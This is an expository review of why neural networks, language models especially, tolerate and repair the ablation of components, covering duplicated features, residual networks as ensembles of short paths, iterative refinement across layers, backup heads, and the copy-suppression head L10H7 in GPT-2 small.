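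A flat minimum doesn't necessarily protect a network against ablation, because flatness concerns small changes to many weights and ablation is one large change. In the two-route model, removing route A raises the error from 0 to ½A², which is 0.5 if A produced the whole output and 0.125 if it produced half. With two weights per route, Kim and Lee's formula gives a sharpness of 2 for every split, so equally flat solutions can differ fourfold in the error that ablation causes. With more weights per route, an even split lowers both the sharpness and the ablation error, but only because each route contributes less of the output.

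### Duplicated features in trained networks

The theory allows both sharing and specialisation, so the extent of duplication has to be measured. The clearest measurements come from image recognition. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained wide networks to classify images, then set all but a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer to zero, without retraining.

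Above a certain size, a random subset of the layer's neurons could replace the whole layer on the training images. About 100 of 512 neurons were enough for CIFAR-10, and about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Doimo and colleagues call these subsets *clones*. Each carried nearly all the information in the layer, and the differences between them looked like independent noise. On new images, adding neurons beyond the minimum reduced the error the way averaging repeated measurements does. The researchers note that this duplication arose without dropout.

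Clones appeared only under two conditions, however, one of which was weight decay. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 without it, the differences between subsets remained strongly correlated and the error no longer fell as it does with averaging. The one-weight case suggests that weight decay matters partly because, once several neurons carry the same feature, the penalty on their outgoing weights is lowest when the output relies on all of them equally.

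The other condition was that the network fit its training data perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the larger subsets reached it over the next 20 passes. On ImageNet, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer got about 8% of the training images wrong, and it had no clones. Apparently it still needed its neurons for features it hadn't yet captured.

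Language models are unlikely to contain clones of whole layers because they can't reach zero error on ordinary text, where the next token is often unpredictable. Duplication might still occur on easy tasks such as IOI, where GPT-2 small had little error left to remove.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, report a looser kind of duplication. (This is Vedant Nanda, not the co-author of Rushing and Nanda.) They took image networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer. In one network, using 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons gave accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the full layer's.

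The amount of redundancy varied with the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, this network needed only a tenth of its neurons for CIFAR-10 but four fifths for distinguishing 102 kinds of flower. A subset of neurons can contain enough information to separate ten broad classes without containing everything in the layer, which helps reconcile this result with the missing clones on ImageNet. Nanda and colleagues found that training penalties meant to make neurons less correlated didn't remove the redundancy, but retraining with a narrower layer reduced it considerably. They suggest that redundancy may be inevitable once a layer is wide enough.

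The method trains a new classifier for every subset of neurons, so it shows that the information is present in many places, but not that the original network would keep working if the other neurons were removed.

Duplication of single units also occurs in very small networks. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, trained a "student" network with 10 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" with 2, and another with 25 units to imitate a teacher with 5. In both, training pushed the student's units into groups, each copying one teacher unit. But the experiment made this outcome likely, because they fixed the weights from the hidden units to the output at small, equal values, and no single unit could grow strong enough to replace a group.

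For language models, the most relevant evidence concerns *circuits*, sets of components and connections that together reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits perform the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also describes an earlier finding that, in models that write out their reasoning before answering, several pathways add the answer to the residual stream in parallel. Each pathway draws on a different part of the text, such as the question or the written reasoning.

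*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a related theorem about two sets of connections that overlap very little but contribute almost the same amounts to the output. If their contributions differ by less than half the margin by which the right answer leads, either set preserves the model's accuracy. The theorem assumes that the duplicate contributions exist, so it explains why researchers can find several circuits for one task but not why training produced them.

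### Why copies alone do not produce compensation

Gradient descent may produce many copies, but if they all run at once, they are passive redundancy, and removing one leaves the others unchanged. Further training would strengthen the remaining copies, because the removal brings back an error to reduce, but this can't explain the compensation seen in ablation experiments, which appears within a single run of the model without any change to the weights.

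Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that sufficiently wide networks tolerate the removal of many neurons after ordinary training with small steps and no dropout. For a network with one hidden layer, the change in error is at most of the order of √(log M / M), where M is the number of neurons left, and it hardly depends on the original number. However, the theorem requires somebody to scale up the remaining neurons after the removal, for example by doubling their contribution if half are gone. In self-repair, the model has to make this kind of adjustment itself.

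The backup heads in GPT-2 small increase their contribution when other heads are removed. They contributed little until Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, whereas copies running at full strength would have been among the main contributors from the start. A copy can increase its contribution only if something it reads depends on the missing component. The parallel routes in the models above cannot respond this way because they never read each other's output.

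## Residual networks as collections of short paths

Transformer layers read each other's output, unlike the parallel routes in those models. But each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information can bypass any given layer on its way to the network's output. A network's architecture might therefore let it tolerate the loss of a layer, regardless of training.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie developed this idea for image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), and they call it the *unravelled view*.

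### Eight paths through three blocks

A residual network adds each block's output to its input through a *skip connection*, which carries the input past the block unchanged. The residual stream of a transformer is a chain of these connections. Let x be the input, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the functions that three blocks compute. The running sum is then

- after block 1: x + f₁(x)
- after block 2: x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))
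- after block 3: x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

At each block, a path from input to output either goes through the block or skips it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. They are easiest to see if the blocks are linear, meaning that a block's output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of its outputs for each. The last line then splits into eight terms, where f₂f₁x means that block 1 processes x and block 2 processes the result:

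x + f₁x + f₂x + f₃x + f₂f₁x + f₃f₁x + f₃f₂x + f₃f₂f₁x

One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Deleting block 2 removes the four terms that contain f₂ and leaves x, f₁x, f₃x and f₃f₁x.

A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and n!/(k!(n−k)!) of them go through exactly k blocks. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27, and more than 95% of paths go through between 19 and 35.

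Deleting any one block removes half of all paths, but most of the short ones survive. In a network of n blocks, each block lies on k/n of the paths of length k, meaning those that pass through k blocks. With 54 blocks, deleting one removes half of the paths of length 27 but only about 9% of those of length 5.

Real blocks are nonlinear, so f₂(x + f₁(x)) doesn't split into one term for x and another for f₁(x). The eight paths are still routes that information can take, but they no longer make separate contributions to the output.

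### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, so each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except that error rose modestly when the block was one of the few that shrink the image. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

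These networks were trained without stochastic depth or any similar disturbance. When Veit and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained with stochastic depth, it was only slightly more resilient. At least in image classifiers, tolerance of a missing block doesn't depend on training with missing blocks.

The error rose gradually as the researchers deleted more blocks. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves only about one path in a thousand, yet the error rose only from about 6% to about 20%. Deleting 20 blocks hurt performance severely. The error also rose gradually as the researchers swapped more pairs of blocks at random, which put some late processing steps before early ones. An *ensemble*, a group of separate models that vote or average their predictions, also gets gradually worse as it loses members, and the paper's title refers to this resemblance.

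Short paths also dominate training. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes, along single paths through the trained 54-block network. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

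They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so the paths in use had an average length of 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. This procedure is a form of stochastic depth. The result shows that a network can learn without its long paths, but it doesn't show what long paths do in a network trained with them.

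*Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) provides further evidence that many short paths can replace a deep network. Its networks have several functions side by side in each block, which adds paths without adding depth. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary.

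### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining, and compared the model's top prediction for each token with that of the intact model. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original top predictions.

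Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers can work in either order. That would make sense if both layers mostly use information that was in the residual stream before either ran.

The layers at either end of the network were the exception. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the initial step that turns tokens into vectors, on which all later layers depend. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. The ensemble comparison therefore applies mainly to the middle of the network.

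Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual architecture lets gradient descent build parallel shallow subnetworks, which would explain both the robustness they found and the self-repair others had reported. Their experiments support the claim about robustness but don't test the one about self-repair, because passive redundancy alone could preserve a prediction.

### How closely residual networks resemble ensembles

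Suppose the layers of a language model form an ensemble, in which each of L layers makes its own attempt at the same transformation and contributes 1/L of the result. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L as L grows. The loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) grows with the square of a small error, so it should shrink in proportion to 1/L.

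In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell in proportion to 1/L^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent, which is consistent with averaging. Liu and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same relation. They also think layers may form groups with different functions and average only within each group.

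This evidence supports the ensemble interpretation, but not self-repair. In Liu and colleagues' account, errors cancel because they are independent, without any layer having to respond to another layer's error.

A more common argument for redundancy is that neighbouring layers have very similar residual streams. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that this is weak evidence. The stream after layer 20 contains everything that the first 19 layers wrote, so it resembles the stream after layer 19 even if layer 20 added something new. They define a measure that equals the number of layers, L, if the streams at different layers are unrelated. If each layer adds something unrelated to what the others add, the measure is only 2L/(L+1), which is always less than 2. Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested scored even lower, largely because their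 layers' contributions were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues don't take this to mean that the models leave layers unused.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a formula that separates the ensemble from everything else. If a factor λ scales the output of every block, then

output = x + λ·Σ fᵢ(x) + λ²·Σ fⱼ′(x)fᵢ(x) + …

The first sum runs over all blocks. Each block in it receives only the original input, so these terms are a true additive ensemble. The second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j, and its terms describe how later blocks respond to earlier ones. The factor fⱼ′(x) describes how block j's output changes when its input changes slightly. A network with 54 blocks has 54 terms in the first sum and 1,431 in the second, so the second sum is negligible only if λ is small.

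Making λ small seems to reduce accuracy. Dherin and Munn trained 100-layer networks without normalisation on CIFAR-10 and got 87.5% accuracy with λ = 1/100 but 89.0% with λ = 1/10. With 1,000 layers, the corresponding values of 1/1,000 and 1/√1,000 gave 81.5% and 86.8%. They suggest that the smaller factor may suppress the interactions between blocks too much.

In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these interactions in two standard image classifiers, one with 8 blocks and one with 16. They ran each network with every combination of blocks switched on or off, 256 for the smaller network and 65,536 for the larger. For each set of blocks, they calculated the part of the output that appears only when the whole set is on. In an additive ensemble, this part would be zero for any set of two or more blocks. Interactions among five blocks were the most prominent in the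 smaller network, and interactions among ten in the larger.

In the smaller network, sets of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total, measured by squared size. Scaling every block's output to 80% increased the smaller sets' share, but it also changed 27% of the predictions. Some of the large interactions may come from the method, since most of the combinations are badly damaged networks that behave differently from the intact one. Even so, Yan and colleagues show that having many short paths doesn't make the blocks independent.

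### Why an additive ensemble does not repair itself

The three-block network shows which paths self-repair depends on. Let w be the vector that converts the stream into the correct token's logit, and keep the blocks linear. Deleting block 1 removes four terms, f₁x, f₂f₁x, f₃f₁x and f₃f₂f₁x. The direct effect of block 1 is only w·f₁x, since the other three terms are part of what later blocks write. Subtracting the change in direct effect from the change in the logit gives

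self-repair = −w·(f₂f₁x + f₃f₁x + f₃f₂f₁x)

In a purely additive ensemble, every block takes only x as input, so these three terms don't exist. The ablation then removes exactly the direct effect, and self-repair is zero. The same holds for nonlinear blocks, as long as none of them takes another's output as input. Only the final normalisation could still produce some repair.

The ensemble view explains why a model survives the loss of a layer. It also roughly fits the finding of McGrath and colleagues that layers are "relatively loosely coupled", meaning that ablating one changes the output of only a few later ones. But in an additive ensemble, no later layer would change at all, so the view doesn't explain why the backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute more when the name movers are missing, or why late MLP layers erase less after an ablation.

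Self-repair requires interactions between layers, and the paths that run through both the ablated block and a later one must lower the correct token's logit on balance. If block 2 instead builds on what block 1 wrote, f₂f₁x raises that logit, and self-repair is negative when block 1 is ablated.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how strongly layers interact in seven language models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. If h is the stream before layer i, and gᵢ and gⱼ are what layer i and a later layer j add to it, the interaction is

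δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

Neighbouring layers in these models are not independent members of an ensemble. When layer i is missing, layer j's output changes by −δ. For neighbouring layers, the typical size of δ was 30–43% of layer j's output at the earliest checkpoint of each model, and 52–80% at the last. Subtracting δ from the residual stream also raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-410M, for example, perplexity rose 11.8-fold when δ was subtracted and 3.5-fold when the random vector was.

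These measurements don't show whether the interactions compensate for missing layers, because Kim and Lim report the size of δ but not its effect on the correct token's logit. The damage from removing δ doesn't show this either, because removing it would do harm whether layer j backs up layer i or builds on it. Removing a backup's response would make the output too large, as in the two-layer model of dropout.

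Defenders of the architectural account can reply that skip connections make compensation possible. If block 1 is removed, block 2 still receives x and can compute from it some of what block 1 would have supplied. In a VGG network, the next layer would receive the wrong kind of input and have no access to the right one. The switch in McGrath and colleagues' toy model also works only because the later component can read both the original input and the earlier component's output.

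This is a good reason to expect self-repair in residual networks and not in networks like VGG. But access to the input doesn't determine what a later layer does with it. In the two-layer model, the same connections are compatible with any value of d, so we also need to explain why training would favour a negative d.

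## Layers that each correct the remaining error

The iterative inference hypothesis could explain a negative d. If each layer corrects the error that remains in a draft prediction, an ablation leaves a larger error for later layers, so they write a larger correction.

Training could favour this behaviour without any damage to the model, because the quality of the draft varies from text to text. In the two-layer model, suppose layer 1 writes a + e instead of a, where e varies across texts with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The expected squared error is then

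(a + c + da − 1)² + (1 + d)²σ²

This reaches zero only if d = −1 and c = 1. Layer 2 then writes 1 − (a + e), which is the error remaining after layer 1. Self-repair is −ad = a, so layer 2 makes up for layer 1's whole average contribution. Layer 2 also contributes regularly in the intact model, adding 0.3 on average if a is 0.7.

However, the calculation makes layer 2's task easier by assuming that the right answer is always 1, so the layer can compute the draft's error. A real layer can correct an error only to the extent that it can compute the right answer from its input.

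### Residual blocks as steps down the loss gradient

The hypothesis began in image recognition. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, divided a residual network into stages, which are groups of blocks with outputs of the same size. They argued that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the remaining blocks refine that estimate rather than build a new representation of the image. This would explain why Veit and colleagues could delete or reorder blocks with so little harm.

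If each block estimates the same final value, the estimates should be right on average and become more precise from block to block. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and its spread shrank within every stage. Some of this shrinking is unavoidable because the target is the feature's own final value, and even a random walk gets closer to its own endpoint.

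Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a similar idea from the training loss. Let hᵢ be the running sum before block i, and let Fᵢ(hᵢ) be what the block adds to it. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at hᵢ, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the block's output is small, it changes the loss by about Fᵢ(hᵢ)·gᵢ. Adding up these changes over the remaining blocks gives

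final loss ≈ loss at hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)·gᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁(hᵢ₊₁)·gᵢ₊₁ + …

Here "loss at hᵢ" means the loss the network would have if it predicted directly from hᵢ. Training lowers the final loss, so it tends to make the dot products negative. A negative dot product means the block moves the running sum down the gradient, so the block resembles a step of gradient descent that changes the running sum instead of the weights. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of a block's output, so it works poorly for blocks that make large changes.

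Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient in four networks trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine of −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The cosine was negative for every block, and more so for later blocks. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the running sum by up to twice its length, and removing them ruined accuracy. The researchers concluded that early blocks mainly build representations and later blocks mainly refine them.

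*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeats this test on a language model, Pythia-6.9B. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, which is small but far more than chance would produce in a space with over eight million dimensions. Even at −0.05, only 0.25% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient, so most of a layer's output does something other than directly reduce the loss.

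A negative cosine also doesn't show that a layer responds to errors. In the two-layer model, suppose a = c = 0.5 and d = 0. The stream is at 0.5 when it reaches layer 2, and the target is 1. Layer 2 writes 0.5, which is straight down the gradient. But it would write the same 0.5 if layer 1 were missing, so there would be no self-repair. The hypothesis can explain self-repair only if the size of the correction depends on the size of the error.

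Running a block again tests this more directly, because a block that corrects errors should reduce the remaining error. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. Without rescaling, the numbers in the network exploded. When the researchers scaled down the block's output, accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on *borderline* images, where a small change in probability would flip the answer. The test set had only about 51 of these images, so the gain was about five images. Loss on the whole test set got worse.

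### Reading the draft between layers

Researchers can look directly at a language model's intermediate predictions. In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

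The method works badly on some other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the last input token. This may be partly because different layers represent the same information in different directions, so the output matrix decodes the earlier layers incorrectly.

The *tuned lens* corrects for this by training a translator for each layer, made up of a matrix and a constant vector. The translator converts that layer's stream into the form that the output matrix takes as input. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The tuned lens's predictions improve smoothly with depth in models where the logit lens produces nonsense.

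The tuned lens's trained translator might pick up information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, the researchers found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, erased them one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relies largely on the same information as the model.

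They also found that Pythia-12B tended to settle on an answer in a later layer if it had taken longer to learn that answer during training. This held on all 11 tasks, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. One would expect this if harder cases need more rounds of correction.

The lenses thus show that the prediction improves gradually across layers, as it should if the hypothesis is true. But an additive ensemble would show the same improvement, because a sum of independent contributions also becomes more accurate as more are added. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to change an intermediate prediction and check whether later components respond.

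### Tasks that remain open until a head completes them

Rushing and Nanda apply the hypothesis to self-repair in terms of tasks, such as copying the right name in the IOI sentences. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An early component writes a signal into the residual stream indicating that a task needs doing.
2. Several later heads are able to do the task. The earliest one that reads the signal does it, and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete.
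3. The other capable heads read this second signal and contribute little.
4. If researchers ablate the first head, the original signal remains and the completion signal is missing, so a later head does the task.

None of these steps requires the model to have been damaged during training. Having several heads capable of the same task is useful in the intact model if the first one sometimes fails to respond, and a completion signal prevents the others from duplicating its work when it does respond. Repair after an ablation would then be a by-product of this ordinary coordination.

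To look for completion signals, Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, then ran the model again with that output added to the stream the head reads from. A head normally never reads its own output, because it reads before it writes. The experiment therefore tests whether a head does less when the result of its work is already present.

Some attention heads have a smaller direct effect when their own output is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda call these heads *self-repressing*. They tested one in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium by adding its output to the stream at one, three and five times its normal size, and the reduction in its direct effect grew in proportion. They also found *self-reinforcing* heads, whose direct effect increased, and heads that showed a mixture of both. They don't report how common each kind is.

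The self-repressing heads fit the argument, but normalisation could also explain them. Adding a large vector to the residual stream increases the stream's norm, so the normalisation before each attention layer shrinks everything else the head reads. Adding a random vector of the same norm would show how much of the reduction comes from this effect. The self-reinforcing heads are harder to reconcile with completion signals, because they do more when the work is already done.

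In another test, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers, which sit in later layers, the same residual stream that the name movers read. The backups then began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that something added to the stream between them normally suppresses the backups. The backups also sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so they can do it without this intervention. But the test is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between, which is itself a drastic ablation, and it doesn't identify what suppresses the backups.

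Rushing and Nanda raise several objections to their own hypothesis. One is that *induction heads*, like previous-token heads, don't seem to be repaired. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model needs these basic operations on almost every text, so it may have dedicated heads for them and no signal to indicate when they are needed. The evidence for this objection is informal and covers only direct effects.

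Some circuits also depend on a fixed order. In the IOI circuit, the *S-inhibition heads* steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They have to run before the name movers, so a head in a later layer couldn't take over from them in time. Finally, some tasks may be too complex for a model to devote several heads to. The hypothesis may therefore apply only to tasks that are simple enough to duplicate and that a late head can still complete.

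### Refinement or distinct stages

How much self-repair the hypothesis can explain depends on how models use their layers. If most layers refine the same prediction, many of them could make up for a missing one, but few could if each layer performs a particular step that the next one needs.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found evidence of refinement in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten school maths problems and measured how much this changed the output of later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. Layers in both halves affected the current prediction about equally. From the middle of the network onward, logit-lens predictions also moved rapidly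 towards the final one. The researchers concluded that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token.

Csordás and colleagues found that models didn't use more of their later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning, as would be expected if they worked through problems in stages. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from those of one with 1.5 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same computation in smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise reports that models under-use their depth across model sizes, training methods and task demands. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths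 did use more layers for later steps, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

The weak influence between late layers is compatible with error correction. A layer that corrects errors should respond when an earlier one is missing, but each response can be small because many small responses can add up. Suppose each layer removes a fraction η of the remaining error. Skipping one layer then raises the output of every later layer by a factor of 1/(1−η), and m later layers together restore a fraction 1 − (1−η)ᵐ of what the missing layer contributed. With η = 0.05 and 40 later layers, each layer's output rises by only about 5%, but together they restore 87% of the missing contribution.

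This calculation spreads the response evenly over all later layers. But in McGrath and colleagues' examples, a single later attention layer responded far more than the others. That fits Rushing and Nanda's version, in which particular heads take over a task, better than one in which every layer corrects equally.

If layers refine a draft, repeating some of them might improve it further. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, using Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B without retraining. In the smallest Gemma model, running a group of layers three times lowered accuracy on a common-sense test for every group they tried, in some cases almost to chance. They then averaged the repeated states with the original one to keep the stream close to normal. Repeating layers 10 to 13 this way raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53%, and the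 best result on school maths was a rise from 25.02% to 26.38%.

These gains are about as large as the reported margins of error (1.2 to 1.3 points), and Lys and colleagues chose the layers using the same common-sense test. Random noise of the same size didn't help, which suggests the repeated layers contributed something useful. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. The results weakly support refinement, and the failure of simple repetition shows that a layer can't usefully process every draft.

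Other experiments support distinct stages. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 15 two-step tasks. In one task, the model has to find a word's opposite and capitalise it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompt contains five solved examples but never shows the intermediate answer, "slow". In logit-lens readings, the intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it in later layers.

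Yang and colleagues also blocked access to the worked examples from a chosen layer onward. When they did this early enough, the models often gave an intermediate answer, as if they had learned only one of the two steps. Blocking access later left the final answer intact. They note that they chose tasks whose steps are easy to separate, so the order may be less clear in ordinary text. But where there is such an order, it limits repair. If an ablation prevents the model from finding "slow", a later layer that only capitalises words can't make up for it.

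Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, report an even sharper transition on multiple-choice questions. They used the logit lens to rank the answer letters after each layer in four models. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, accuracy on a common-sense test jumped from 0.26, about chance, to 0.87 at layer 25. Accuracy was 0.86 after the final layer, so the last 11 layers didn't improve it. The jump came at the same layer on all four sets of questions, and further training on such questions didn't move it.

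The change was less abrupt in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on the same test jumped from 0.24 to 0.63 at layer 18 of 32 and then climbed to 0.80. This looks like a decision followed by refinement. Qwen's accuracy on another test also kept rising after layer 25, from 0.57 to 0.77, when the labels were Roman numerals. The transition was less distinct when Qwen wrote out solutions to maths problems.

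A jump in the logit lens may also exaggerate how suddenly a model reaches its answer. The model could work out the right option over many layers and convert it into a letter only at layer 25. The lens would miss the earlier progress because it measures only the letters. Ablating layer 25 would be a better test of self-repair. If a later layer then produced the letter instead, choosing the letter would be a task that several layers can do, as Rushing and Nanda propose.

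Refinement and stages can coexist, and the evidence for refinement is strongest in the later part of the network. Rushing and Nanda also found many repaired heads there, so the hypothesis is most plausible for the repair of heads that directly support a prediction. It is less plausible for the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found in late MLP layers, because layers that correct errors would regularly lower the favoured token's logit only if earlier layers regularly made it too high.

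## Calibration and the suppression of overconfident predictions

The training loss depends only on the final logits, so an early component can push a logit too high as long as a later one brings it back down. Ablating the early component reduces this later correction, called erasure, and the formula counts the reduction as self-repair.

### Why training rewards calibrated probabilities

For each token of training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Differentiating this with respect to the logit zᵢ of any token i gives

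∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and yᵢ is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it didn't. Gradient descent raises the logit when this difference is negative and lowers it when it is positive.

Suppose a token comes next in 60% of contexts of a certain kind. Averaged over those contexts, the gradient is pᵢ − 0.6, which is zero only when the model gives the token a probability of 60%. Training therefore favours *calibration*, meaning that the probabilities a model assigns match how often the predicted tokens occur. It can calibrate the model only for kinds of context that the model can distinguish.

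The training loss penalizes overconfidence heavily near certainty. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by 0.009 if the token is right. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 2.3, because every other token has become about ten times less probable. The increase lowers the expected loss only if the token is right at least 99.6% of the time.

### A copying head and its suppressor

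The following illustrative example uses log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). If the other logits stay fixed, adding 1 to a token's logit adds 1 to its log-odds, so the self-repair formula also works in these units.

Suppose a copying head raises the log-odds of a token that appeared earlier in the text by 2.0. Without the head, the model would give the token log-odds of 0, or a probability of 50%. With it, the probability is 88%, but the token is right only 60% of the time. The average gradient of the loss on the token's logit is 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28, so training pushes the logit down, toward the best log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

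Now let a later component subtract about 80% of whatever the copying head writes. It cancels 1.595 of the 2.0 and leaves the ideal 0.405. Ablating the copying head silences this suppressor as well, so the log-odds fall to 0:

self-repair = −0.405 − (−2.0) = 1.595

| | Log-odds | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head alone | 2.0 | 88% | 0.927 |
| Copying head and suppressor | 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 |
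| Copying head ablated, suppressor falls silent | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Copying head ablated, suppressor still subtracts 1.595 | −1.595 | 17% | 1.142 |

Self-repair is about four fifths of the head's direct effect. In the two-layer model's notation, a = 2, c = 0 and d is about −0.8, whereas a backup would have a positive c.

Self-repair also requires the suppressor to respond to the copying head. A suppressor that always subtracted 1.595 would give the same prediction in the intact model but no repair, as the last row of the table shows. Training should favour a suppressor that responds to the copying head, because a constant subtraction would make predictions worse wherever that head is inactive.

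### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small contains a head that works much like this suppressor. It is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit, and its label is L10H7, for head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what it does on ordinary web text. They describe its main role in three steps, which the phrase "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

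1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, here "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss. In a sample of these, 80% met the criteria for all three steps.

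The head's weights show the same pattern. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96% of tokens, when the residual stream contains a strong prediction of the token, the head's weights give that token the highest attention score.

They then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect, measured by how far the model's probabilities moved from their normal values.

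That figure depends on how the head's effect is measured. The stripped-down head preserved 82% of the original head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of the size of its effects on individual predictions. The test is also not very specific to this head, because its two parts preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. L10H7 still scored highest, and the evidence from its weights doesn't depend on this test.

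L10H7 also makes the model less overconfident. McDougall and colleagues compared the model's stated probabilities with its accuracy, with and without the direct contribution of each head. Most heads increased the model's overconfidence, while L10H7 and the other negative heads reduced it, and L10H7 had the largest effect. L10H7 also raised the *entropy* of the predictions, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens.

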